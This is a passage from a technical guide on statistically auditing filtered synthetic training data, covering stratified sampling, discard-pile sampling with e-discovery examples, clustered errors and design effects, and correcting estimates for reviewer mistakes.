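Estimating the overall error rate conflicts with catching risky defects because Neyman's formula gives small categories fewer reviews. A group of 100 risky revisions barely affects the overall error rate, so an auditor who cares only about that rate has little reason to look for them. A developer who fears even one defect among them has to set a minimum number of risky reviews separately.

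In this example, the compromise takes 690 reviews, 299 of risky items and 391 of ordinary ones. It gives the team a 95% chance of finding the critical defect and an overall estimate as precise as Neyman allocation gives with 600 reviews. The better chance of detection therefore requires only 90 more reviews.

The number of reviews needed rises quickly with the number of categories. A developer who wants a 95% chance of finding a 1% fault in each of 20 topics needs 5,980 reviews, or about 500 hours at five minutes each. Equal allocation is also less attractive when the risky category is very small. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 revisions were risky, with the same error rates, splitting the 600 reviews equally would make the variance of the overall estimate 82% higher than a simple random sample would.

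The earlier acceptance plan, which passes a batch if a sample of 390 revisions contains at most 7 bad ones, assumes a simple random sample. If most of the 390 came from the risky category, an acceptable batch would usually fail. An auditor who wants to pass or fail each category can use a separate plan for each, with its own error rates and acceptance number.

### Choosing the categories

A category is useful if it has an unusual error rate or unusually harmful errors. The auditor must also be able to assign every revision to a category before sampling. The pipelines described earlier already produce several kinds of information that could be used for this.

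| Basis for categories | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Labels on the prompts | Minder and colleagues' judge rejected about 9% of reflections on the most harmful documents and at most 4% on benign ones |
| Possible severity | A list of subjects where an error could be critical | Weapons, suicide and drug doses |
| Closeness to the threshold | The filter's score | Lowet and Kurzeja required 9 out of 10 for alignment, so a conversation with a 9 only just passed |
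| Disagreement between judges | A second judge's verdicts | Delage and colleagues' two judges gave harm rates up to 13 points apart |
| Principle applied | The pipeline's records | Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each revision |

The auditor has to assign categories by how serious an error could be, because the actual severity of a defect is known only after someone reads the revision. The potential severity is usually clear from the prompt.

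Scores and disagreements between judges probably separate good revisions from bad ones better than topics do, but they rely on models that may miss the same errors as the filter. A bad revision that both judges rate highly would go into the ordinary category. Topic labels are less prone to this problem. A sensible design might combine scores with topics, for example by dividing each of three topic groups into revisions that passed narrowly and those that passed comfortably. Dividing much further would leave some groups with too few reviews to support any conclusions.

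*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a warning flag can work very well for one type of error and badly for another. The researchers studied how developers change "skills", packages of instructions for AI agents. A model labelled the changes in 1,220 records and marked some labels as low-confidence. Two of the researchers then checked a random sample of 293 records and all 35 records with a low-confidence label, 10 of which were already in the sample.

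The reviewers removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence labels (82%), compared with about 4% of all labels in the random sample, so the flag was very good at finding labels that the model should not have given. But missing labels were the most common error in the random sample, where the reviewers added 136 labels and removed only 30. In the 25 extra flagged records, they removed 25 labels and added 2. An audit of only the flagged records would have wrongly suggested that the model's main error was giving too many labels.

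Wu and colleagues correctly left the 25 extra records out of their accuracy estimate because they had deliberately oversampled them, but weighting the records would have let them use every review. The 35 flagged records would each count once, since the reviewers read all of them, and the other 283 reviewed records would each count about 4.2 times to represent the 1,185 unflagged records.

### Using a pilot to set the allocation

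Neyman's formula requires the error rates the auditor is trying to estimate. Choi and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 reviews per category. They add half an error to each category's error count and one to its review count, so that no estimated rate is exactly zero, and then use these rates to divide the remaining reviews.

A pilot of ten items per category is too small when errors are rare. In the running example, a pilot of 10 risky revisions contains no bad ones 39% of the time. The ordinary pilot usually has none either, and the formula then gives both categories the same estimated risk and divides the remaining reviews almost in proportion to their sizes.

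With a larger pilot, the auditor cannot simply pool the pilot with the later reviews, because the pilot's results affect how many later reviews each category gets. A category whose pilot sample happens to contain too few errors gets fewer later reviews to correct the estimate than one whose sample contains too many. Pooled estimates of the error rate are therefore slightly too low on average.

Choi and colleagues remove this bias by counting the pilot's errors as they are and using only the later reviews to estimate the error rate among the remaining items. For a category with *N* items and a pilot of *m*, the estimate is

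[errors in the pilot + (N − m) × error rate in the later sample] / N.

When the category is large, the pilot barely changes this estimate, so its reviews are nearly wasted. Suppose the team uses 200 of its 600 reviews for a pilot of 100 per category and finds 1 bad ordinary revision and 9 bad risky ones. The formula then assigns 84 of the remaining 400 reviews to the risky category. This allocation is sensible, but the variance is about 18% higher than that of a simple random sample of 600.

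If the pipeline has not changed much, results from the previous batch are a better guide because they require no additional reviews and do not bias the new estimate. For a first batch, a rough guess is usually good enough, since the variance changes little near the optimal allocation. A developer who doesn't know which category is worse can start with proportional allocation and set a minimum number of reviews for the dangerous categories.

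### Giving each revision its own chance of selection

An auditor can use the risk score directly to give each revision its own chance of selection, rather than sorting revisions into a few broad categories. To keep the estimate unbiased, the auditor weights each sampled revision by the inverse of that chance, so a revision with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 revisions. The estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of the bad revisions in the sample, divided by the size of the accepted set.

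Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind at the image-sharing company Pinterest. It estimates each day what share of the views on the site went to content that broke a given policy. Each image or video gets a sampling weight of

views^ν × (score^γ + ε),

where the score comes from the company's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the sample favours popular and risky content, and the small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection.

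To draw the sample, the system generates a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −ln(U)/weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. A language model labels most of the sampled items, and people check some of its labels. The risk scores affect only which items enter the sample, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When the company updates its safety models, Dobi and colleagues compare estimates based on the old and new scores to confirm that they agree.

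In a year of daily use, adding the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. This makes it much easier to collect examples of violations, but does not by itself show how much more precise the estimates became. In the running example, equal allocation raises the share of bad revisions in the sample from 1.8% to 5% without making the overall estimate any more precise.

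The exponent γ controls how strongly selection favors risky revisions. If scores were perfectly accurate probabilities of error, γ = 1 would select revisions in proportion to their risk. In the running example, this would give 300 reviews from each category and be no more precise than a simple random sample. When errors are rare, the best choice is close to γ = 0.5, which selects revisions in proportion to the square root of their risk. Since the risky revisions are nine times as likely to be bad, they should have three times the chance of selection. This gives 450 ordinary reviews and 150 risky ones, almost the same as Neyman allocation.

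In a simulation where 0.5% of items were violations, Dobi and colleagues still obtained intervals about half as wide with γ = 1 as with sampling by views alone. Violations had an average score of 0.8 and other items 0.2, so the scores rose much more slowly than the true risk. An auditor who wants to copy the method therefore needs to know at least roughly how the filter's scores relate to actual error rates.

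Very unequal selection chances can make the estimate unstable. Suppose a low risk score gives a revision a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, and it is sampled and turns out to be bad. It would add 10,000 bad revisions to the estimate, or 10 percentage points in a set of 100,000. Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted items can dominate a day's result, and they monitor the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

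That figure falls when the weights are uneven, but it doesn't reflect any benefit from choosing the right items. For the Neyman allocation above, it is about 540, although the 600 reviews are as informative as 760 random ones. Setting a minimum chance of selection gives more direct protection. If every revision keeps at least half the chance it would have in a simple random sample, even a useless score can at most roughly double the variance.

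### Sampling the discard pile

The revisions that the filter rejected can form another stratum, which shows how much good data the filter throws away.

Lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. There may be millions to search, so software often decides which ones lawyers read. In an *elusion test*, lawyers read a random sample of the documents the software excluded and record what share were relevant. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which the plaintiff had to redo part of its search and run this test.

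A search can miss many relevant documents even when its elusion rate, the share of unselected documents that are relevant, is low. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives the example of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software selects 100,000 documents, and 55,000 of these are relevant. It therefore finds only 55% of the relevant documents, even though the 45,000 it misses make up only 5% of the 900,000 it didn't select.

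For filtered revisions, the figures can be misleading in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, the filter kept 95% of all the good revisions, yet 24% of the revisions it discarded (5,167 of 21,580) were good. That share is high because the filter discarded few revisions and most revisions were good to begin with.

A full audit has to sample every group of documents. Magistrate judge Gilbert (2018) ordered three samples in the price-fixing case *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*: 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded from review. An expert had to judge all 3,000 as one mixed set, without knowing which group each came from. The parties then multiplied each group's rate of relevant documents by the group's size, as in any stratified estimate.

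ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* applies the same sample sizes to an invented case.

| Pile | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by reviewers | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by reviewers | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

Auditors who test only the unread pile assume that the reviewers were always right. They count 250,000 relevant documents found and 80,000 missed, so the search appears to have found 76% of the relevant documents. The full sample shows that it found 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

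Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but the problem also occurs in practice. He cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample suggested that the search had found 100% of the relevant documents, while a random sample of the whole collection indicated 64%. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the study used 45,004 documents from a public opioid archive and 24 reviewers. The software had passed every relevant document to the reviewers, who wrongly marked some as irrelevant. Courts had already rejected plans to sample only the unread documents, in a lawsuit against Uber in 2024 and in one over insulin prices in 2025.

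A data pipeline can lose good revisions at several steps. In Lowet and Kurzeja's pipeline, for example, an audit of only the low-scoring conversations would miss good ones that the rules on product names and stock phrases removed. Each reason for rejection should therefore be a separate stratum, if the pipeline records it.

Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the document-review company Relativity, think a simple random sample of the whole collection is enough for most lawsuits. Such a sample covers every pile, so it avoids the mistake in the invented case. For filtered revisions, separate samples seem better, because the accepted set needs far more reviews than the discards. A sample of 300 discarded revisions would contain about 72 good ones, which would put the share of good revisions among all discards between 19% and 29%, or about 4,100 to 6,200 lost revisions. That range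 is probably precise enough to decide whether the filter is too strict.

Estimating the share of bad revisions that the filter stops is harder. Reviewing 300 discards and 600 items from the accepted set would give an estimate of about 90%, but the uncertainty in the accepted set alone leaves a range of 86% to 95%. Reviewing more discards would hardly narrow this range.

Lawyers have often overlooked this difference. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for implying that a sample's stated margin of error also applies to the share of relevant documents found. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, reviewers find 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 discards. The elusion rate is between about 0.35% and 1.2%, which looks precise, but the search could have found anywhere from 41% to 83% of the relevant documents. The true uncertainty is wider still, because this range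 treats the total number of relevant documents as known when that total is also estimated from a sample.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 points with 95% confidence. This number comes from essentially the same formula as the 385-item sample, but with a smaller margin of error.

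Reviewing the discards can also reveal a distortion that no sample of the accepted set would show. If a filter rejects most good revised answers about drug overdoses because the subject resembles the harmful cases, every accepted answer may be fine, but the model will see few examples of how to handle that subject well. Comparing the share of good answers rejected in each topic would expose this. Reviewing answers just above and just below the threshold is especially useful. If nearly all the answers on both sides are good, the developer could lower the threshold to keep more data, then draw a new sample to check the larger set.

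## Do errors that share a cause spoil the arithmetic?

Automatic errors often share a cause. If a model misunderstands a prompt, all four of its revisions may be bad in the same way. A badly worded principle can spoil many of the revisions made with it, and a filter that can't detect one kind of mistake can let through dozens of near-copies of it. The sampling formulas in the earlier sections multiply probabilities as if the reviews were independent, which raises the question of whether they hold for such data.

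Klie and colleagues write that their audit model "assumes that instances and errors are made independent". This assumption is unnecessary for a simple random sample from a finished dataset. The grouping of errors does matter when reviewers read whole prompts or files, when a developer applies the result to future batches, and when the danger is a small set of identical faults.

### Why a random draw is unaffected

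Suppose an accepted set has 100,000 revisions, four for each of 25,000 prompts, and 1,000 of the revisions are bad. The bad ones might belong to 1,000 different prompts, or they might be all four revisions of 250 prompts. In a simple random sample, every set of 299 revisions is equally likely, so the chance of finding no bad ones is the number of possible samples with only good revisions divided by the number of all possible samples. Both cases have 99,000 good revisions, so the chance is the same, just under 5%.

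The causes of the errors are irrelevant because the randomness comes from the draw. This also holds for the upper bounds, the Clopper–Pearson interval and the acceptance plans. Klie and colleagues note that inspection happens after the annotators have finished, so the draw does not depend on how the errors arose. They advise sampling whole sentences instead of single labelled names. This gives reviewers useful context, but a random sample of names would also be valid.

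Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, tested this point on strongly clustered data. They simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters, where a treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half. They drew 10,000 random samples, each containing about 1% of the units. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the clusters, contained the true average effect 95.0% of the time. Standard errors that allowed for clustering were about seven times too large.

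"When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?" calls clustering "in essence a design problem". The larger, clustered standard errors would have been correct if the 100 clusters had been a random sample from 1,000. The data look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know how the sample was drawn.

### When reviewers read whole prompts

Reading all four revisions of a prompt together saves time, because the reviewer has to understand the prompt only once. But if the four tend to be all good or all bad, each one read after the first adds less information.

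To calculate the loss, give each bad revision a mark of 1 and each good one a mark of 0. The variance of one mark is p(1 − p), where *p* is the bad-acceptance rate. Let ρ be the correlation between the marks of two revisions of the same prompt. If every prompt has *m* revisions, the variance of the number of bad ones in a randomly drawn prompt is

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p).

The first term adds up the variances of the *m* marks, and the second adds the covariance of each pair, counted in both orders. Unrelated revisions would have only the first term. Dividing the total by that term gives the design effect:

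1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With four revisions per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. A sample of 600 revisions from 150 whole prompts is therefore only as precise as 600/2.5 = 240 independent reviews. At an error rate of 1.8%, the standard error rises from 0.54 to 0.86 percentage points. A correlation of 0.5 is strong, because it means that if one revision of a prompt is bad, each of the others has a 51% chance of being bad.

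Researchers have measured such correlations in tests of language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each prompt. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied maths problems that share a template and programming tasks that share a code repository.

| Items in a group | Correlation | Items per group | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from one template | 0.74 | 10 | 7.7 |
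| Answers to one prompt | 0.258 | 20 | 5.9 |
| Programming tasks from one repository | 0.037 | 20 | 1.7 |

Because the range is so wide, a developer needs to measure the correlation in its own data, using the reviewers' yes/no marks and not the filter's quality scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.003) between the scores of questions about the same paragraph, but a correlation of 0.064 in whether those scores fell in the top tenth.

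When groups differ in size, using their average size understates the information lost. Noonan replaces *m* with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Suppose 600 revisions come from 100 files, of which 90 hold one revision each and 10 hold 51 each. The average is 6 per file, but Noonan's formula gives 43.5. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.25 instead of 1.5. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, accepts the average as an approximation, which is reasonable only when the groups are similar in size.

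Reviewing every revision of a prompt, rather than just one, saves time only if errors within a prompt are weakly correlated. Suppose each prompt has four revisions, and the first takes five minutes to review and each of the others takes two. Reviewing 150 whole prompts then takes 27.5 hours. If the correlation is 0.5, this gives the same precision as reviewing 240 revisions from different prompts, which would take only 20 hours. If the correlation is 0.1, it gives the same precision as about 460 such revisions, which would take 38 hours. The two methods take the same time when the correlation is about 0.27.

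The first 600 rows of a file are a much worse sample than 600 revisions from random prompts, because neighbouring rows often share a topic, template or production date. Even if the file were picked at random, a correlation of 0.05 among its rows would give a design effect of about 31, so the 600 reviews would give only as much information as about 19 independent ones. If the file is simply the first one in the folder, it may also be unrepresentative, which the design effect does not correct for.

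### When a grouped sample is clean

The design effect describes the variance of an estimate, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of finding no errors. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that grouping makes a sample with no errors more likely, and warns against entering the reduced sample size into an exact binomial interval.

Suppose 1% of revisions are bad and reviewers read all four revisions for each of 75 prompts, 300 in total. If errors are independent, there is a 5% chance that the sample contains no bad revisions. If bad revisions always come in complete sets of four, the chance is 47%. If errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 21% under Kaur's preferred model, the beta-binomial, which gives each prompt its own error rate. Accounting for the correlation by reducing the sample size to 120 would instead give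 30%.

An auditor can avoid modeling how errors are related by counting prompts instead of revisions. If 299 randomly drawn prompts contain no bad revisions, the 95% upper bound on the share of prompts with any bad revision is 1%. When every prompt has four revisions, the share of bad revisions cannot exceed the share of prompts with a bad revision, so the 1% bound applies to revisions too. This bound holds for any pattern of errors but requires 1,196 reviews, compared with 299 for revisions drawn individually.

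The audit report should also state which unit it counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot work out the rate per response.

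### Standard errors clustered by prompt

Once reviewers have read whole prompts, the auditor can calculate the uncertainty directly from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences, to tests of language models. For an audit, the calculation is:

1. For each prompt, count the bad revisions and subtract the number expected at the overall observed rate.
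2. Square each difference and add up the squares.
3. Take the square root and divide by the total number of revisions read.

In symbols, if prompt *c* has x_c bad revisions out of m_c, and p̂ is the observed rate among all *n* revisions,

SE = √[Σ (x_c − m_c p̂)²] / n.

Suppose reviewers find 12 bad revisions among 600 from 150 prompts, a rate of 2%. Two prompts have four bad revisions each, one has two, and two have one each. The clustered standard error is 1.01 points, whereas the ordinary formula gives 0.57. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0% to 4%, instead of 0.9% to 3.1%. If the 12 bad revisions had come from 12 different prompts, the clustered standard error would have been 0.55 points, close to the ordinary one.

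Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one on DROP, which has about 16 questions per reading passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths questions in ten languages. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it was 1.10 times as large. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. *evalci* (2026) provides the method as a Python library.

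Clustered standard errors share the Wald interval's flaw of shrinking to zero when reviewers find no bad revisions. They are also unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tested a related method that repeatedly resamples whole groups from the data. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with 10. For programming tasks, the figure fell to 53% with two repositories and 0% with one, because a single group contains no information about differences between groups.

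Qiu obtained much better intervals by taking the correlation from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. These intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the same kinds of concentrated samples. A developer who has audited similar batches could do the same. When there are few groups, Anglin recommends also replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one (2.09 for 20 groups). In a simulation with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, this raised coverage from 93.0% to 94.7%.

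For a random sample of single revisions, clustering by prompt makes almost no difference, because few prompts appear twice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors of 1.000 in a large collection of human votes on chatbot answers, where prompts rarely recur. Clustering a random sample of revisions by a few large groups, such as 16 principles, could make the interval far too wide, as in the simulation by Abadie and colleagues.

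Shared prompts can even help when a developer compares two models or filters, because differences between prompts affect both equally. *Who Gets Named* therefore compares models within each prompt, and warns that applying the design effect to this comparison would correct in the wrong direction.

### When the result has to hold for future batches

A verdict on future batches is less certain than one on the finished dataset, partly because new batches may use new templates, principles and prompts.

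Suppose a batch uses ten prompt templates, each with a 10% chance of being faulty. A faulty template produces bad revisions 18% of the time, and a sound one never does. If the current batch has one faulty template, its error rate is 1.8%, and a large random sample will estimate that accurately. But a new batch with ten new templates has a 35% chance of containing no faulty templates and a 26% chance of containing at least two, which would make its error rate 3.6% or more.

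Qiu measured the same effect with maths problems. Between draws, the score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and by 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Increasing the problems per template from five to ten, with the number of templates fixed, reduced the variation by only about 2%. An audit of a process should therefore cover as many templates, principles and prompts as possible, with few revisions from each.

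Too few groups can also make a difference look more certain than it is. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), one version of an AI code-review system found a planted bug in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance 1.7% of the time. But the 24 runs were three repeats of each of eight cases, and allowing for this raised the figure to 6.25%. Kwon estimates that a useful test would need 12 to 25 cases and that more repeats would not help.

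### Finding a small family of identical faults

Suppose 50 of 100,000 accepted revisions repeat the same dangerous mistake. A random sample of 600 misses all of them with a probability of about

(1 − 600/100,000)^50 = 74%.

Fifty unrelated faults would be as hard to find as fifty with a shared cause, so the formula is still correct. Raising the chance of detection to 95% would take about 5,800 reviews. But the poisoning experiments suggest that near-identical faults may do more harm in training, and their similarity offers another way to find them.

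Software can convert each revision into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group revisions whose embeddings are close. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to test prompts and estimates that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by 1.3 to 5.6 times.

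Suppose the software finds 400 groups with at least 20 members each, which together contain 16,000 revisions. Reviewers read one randomly chosen revision from each group, and use the other 200 of their 600 reviews for a random sample of the remaining 84,000 revisions. If the 50 faulty revisions form one group, reviewers are certain to read one of them.

This works only if reviewers cover every large group. If the software had instead sorted the whole dataset into 20,000 groups and reviewers had drawn 600 at random, the chance of including the faulty group would be only 3%, compared with 26% for a simple random sample. The chance is lower because a group of 50 is no more likely to be drawn than a group of one.

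The grouping also has to match the fault. If the software splits the family of 50 faulty revisions into five groups of ten, each falls below the size limit, and the chance of finding a faulty revision drops to about 11%. If it mixes the 50 with 150 similar but harmless revisions, reviewing one revision from that group finds the fault only a quarter of the time. Embeddings mostly reflect subject and wording, so they may scatter the errors from a faulty principle across many topics. Grouping by the pipeline's records of prompts, templates and principles is a better way to find those errors.

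### What reading one item per group gives up

A sample with one revision per large group estimates the overall error rate only if the auditor weights the results, as in any stratified sample. Even then, the estimate is imprecise because it relies on 200 reviews for 84% of the data. If the budget allows, it is better to keep the full random sample of 600 to measure the rate and add the 400 group reviews as a separate search.

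Giving every group equal weight measures how common errors are in the average group rather than overall. Llewellyn and colleagues do this deliberately, and it lowered one model's score on a set of attacks from 31% to about 25%. That may be sensible for a test whose designers happened to write many versions of one attack. But a model trains on every copy of a revision, so an estimate of the bad-acceptance rate has to count them all.

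The item reviewed from each group should be chosen at random. *Backprompting* (2025) describes a way to label synthetic health advice with less human work, in which people label only the item at the centre of each group and software copies that label to the rest. This works if all the items in a group deserve the same label. In a mixed group, the central item may be good while the unusual ones are bad, and reviewers would never see the unusual ones.

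Reviewers can also use *adaptive cluster sampling*, which the statistician Thompson introduced in 1990. They start with a random sample and, whenever they find a case, examine its neighbours. *A mixture model for rare and clustered populations under adaptive cluster sampling* (2014) gives endangered species and people with rare diseases as typical subjects. For revisions, the neighbours of a bad revision would be its near-duplicates.

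The follow-up shows how large the family is, but reviewers still have to find its first member. Adding the copies to the count can also badly distort the estimate. If a random sample of 600 contains one bad revision and the follow-up finds its 49 copies, a simple count gives 50 bad revisions out of 649, or 7.7%. Thompson's method, as *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (2021) explains it, amounts to giving each item in the original sample the average result of its group and then averaging over that sample. All 50 revisions in this group are bad, so the one in the original sample counts as one bad revision out of 600, or 0.17%.

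## What if the human reviewers make mistakes?

The calculations so far assume that reviewers make no mistakes, but reviewers miss some bad revisions and flag some good ones. *Reviewer sensitivity* is the share of bad revisions that a reviewer marks as bad. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good revisions that a reviewer marks as bad.

A larger sample can make up for errors that reviewers miss. False alarms are harder to deal with when bad revisions are rare, because reviewers then read far more good revisions that they could flag by mistake.

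### Missed errors

Reviewers find a bad revision only if the sample includes one and they recognise it. If *p* is the bad-acceptance rate and *Se* is reviewer sensitivity, each review has a p × Se chance of finding a bad revision. The chance of finding at least one in *n* reviews is therefore

1 − (1 − p × Se)^n.

If 1% of revisions are bad and reviewers catch 70% of them, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes 427 reviews, compared with 299 if reviewers caught every bad revision. When reviewers find no bad revisions in a sample of n, the rule of three's upper bound on the bad rate becomes 3/(n × Se), where Se is the fraction of bad revisions that reviewers catch.

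| Reviewer sensitivity | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding a 1% error rate | Upper bound after 300 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 332 | 1.1% |
| 70% | 427 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 598 | 2.0% |
| 30% | 998 | 3.3% |

Missed errors also let more bad batches pass an acceptance plan. Under the plan that allows at most 7 bad revisions in 390 reviews, a batch with a 3% error rate passes 10% of the time if reviewers catch every bad revision, but 28% of the time if they catch only 80% of them.

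Vets have long faced this problem when they try to show that a country or herd is free of a disease, because their tests miss some infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*. Officials choose a *design prevalence*, the lowest infection rate they want to detect, and calculate the probability that the survey would find no positives at that rate. The tolerable rate in an audit corresponds to the design prevalence.

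*Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a survey for African swine fever that officials planned on the island of Atauro in Timor-Leste. They assumed a test sensitivity of 98% and a design prevalence of 10%. With these values, the formula above gives 29.05 samples. Their software, which also allowed for false positives and a population of 5,000, gave 29.

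### False alarms

Suppose 1% of revisions are bad, and reviewers catch 80% of them but wrongly flag 2% of the good ones. On average, 1,000 reviews produce these results.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad revisions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good revisions | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| Total | 27.8 | 972.2 | 1,000 |

The reviewers flag 2.8% of the revisions, nearly three times the true error rate, and about 71% of their flags are wrong. If every flag counts as a bad revision, this batch passes the 390-review plan only 15% of the time, instead of 96%. Even a batch with no bad revisions would fail more than half the time.

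The simplest solution is to check every flag again. Meletis and colleagues explain that surveys for rare diseases usually assume no false positives, because vets investigate each positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. They warn that this assumption may fail if the disease is common or nobody does confirmatory tests. For revisions, checking every flag again means a second, more careful reading of about 28 items per 1,000. If that reading settles every flag correctly, the only mistakes left are the errors reviewers failed to flag.

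Without a second reading, the auditor has to allow for some false alarms. With a false-alarm rate *F*, the share of revisions that reviewers flag is on average

r = p × Se + (1 − p) × F,

and the number of flags in a large batch follows a binomial distribution with this rate. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* uses this model to compare a population at the design prevalence with one that has no infection. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade"* gives a version for small populations, which the epidemiologists Cameron and Baldock devised.

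The auditor then sets a cut-off for the number of flags. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates such cut-offs for two tapeworm infection tests, one for people and one for pigs. In a survey of 500, officials can conclude that fewer than 1% are infected only if there are fewer than 15 positives with the human test, or fewer than 8 with the pig test, which gives fewer false positives. If officials overestimate a test's false-positive rate, they set the cut-off too high and may declare an infected region free of disease.

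A cut-off also requires many reviews when the error rate is low. With the reviewers in the example, distinguishing a batch with 1% bad revisions from one with none takes about 4,100 reviews, if we allow a 5% chance of mistaking either batch for the other. If someone correctly rechecks every flag, 373 reviews and about ten rechecks give a 95% chance of finding a bad revision in the 1% batch.

### Correcting the flagged rate

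An auditor who knows both error rates can work backwards from the share of revisions flagged. Expanding the formula for *r* gives

r = F + p × (Se − F),

and solving for *p* gives

p = (r − F) / (Se − F).

In the example, this is (2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 1%, the true rate. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen (1978) wrote in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

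The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The table uses the same 2.78% of revisions flagged and the same sensitivity of 80%.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25% |
| 1.5% | 1.63% |
| 2% | 1.00% |
| 2.5% | 0.36% |
| 3% | −0.29% |

The assumed sensitivity matters much less here. Changing it from 60% to 100% lowers the corrected rate only from 1.3% to 0.8%.

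A true rate can't be negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative estimate means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed rate. In a small sample, chance can also produce a negative estimate.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate the reviewers' error rates by giving them items whose true status is known. If they review *m* known-bad items and *k* known-good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

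[r(1 − r)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)² × F(1 − F)/k] / (Se − F)².

The three terms represent uncertainty from the audit sample, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. When *p* is small, the second term almost disappears because of its p² factor, but the third stays large. For 1,000 reviews at a 1% error rate, the standard errors are as follows.

| Information about the reviewers | Standard error (points) |
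|---|---|
| They make no mistakes | 0.31 |
| Both error rates are known exactly | 0.67 |
| Estimated from 100 bad and 2,000 good items | 0.78 |
| Estimated from 100 bad and 200 good items | 1.42 |

In the last row, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.8%, too wide to show whether the batch is fit to use. More reviews would hardly help, since the standard error would still be about 1.26 points even if reviewers read all 100,000 revisions. Choi and colleagues likewise point out that a larger human audit of model answers can't remove uncertainty about the checkers. They add that if nothing is known about the reviewers' reliability, a single verdict per item is generally not enough to determine the true rate.

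Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with very few known-good cases, which here are uninfected people. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated infection rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the earlier study.

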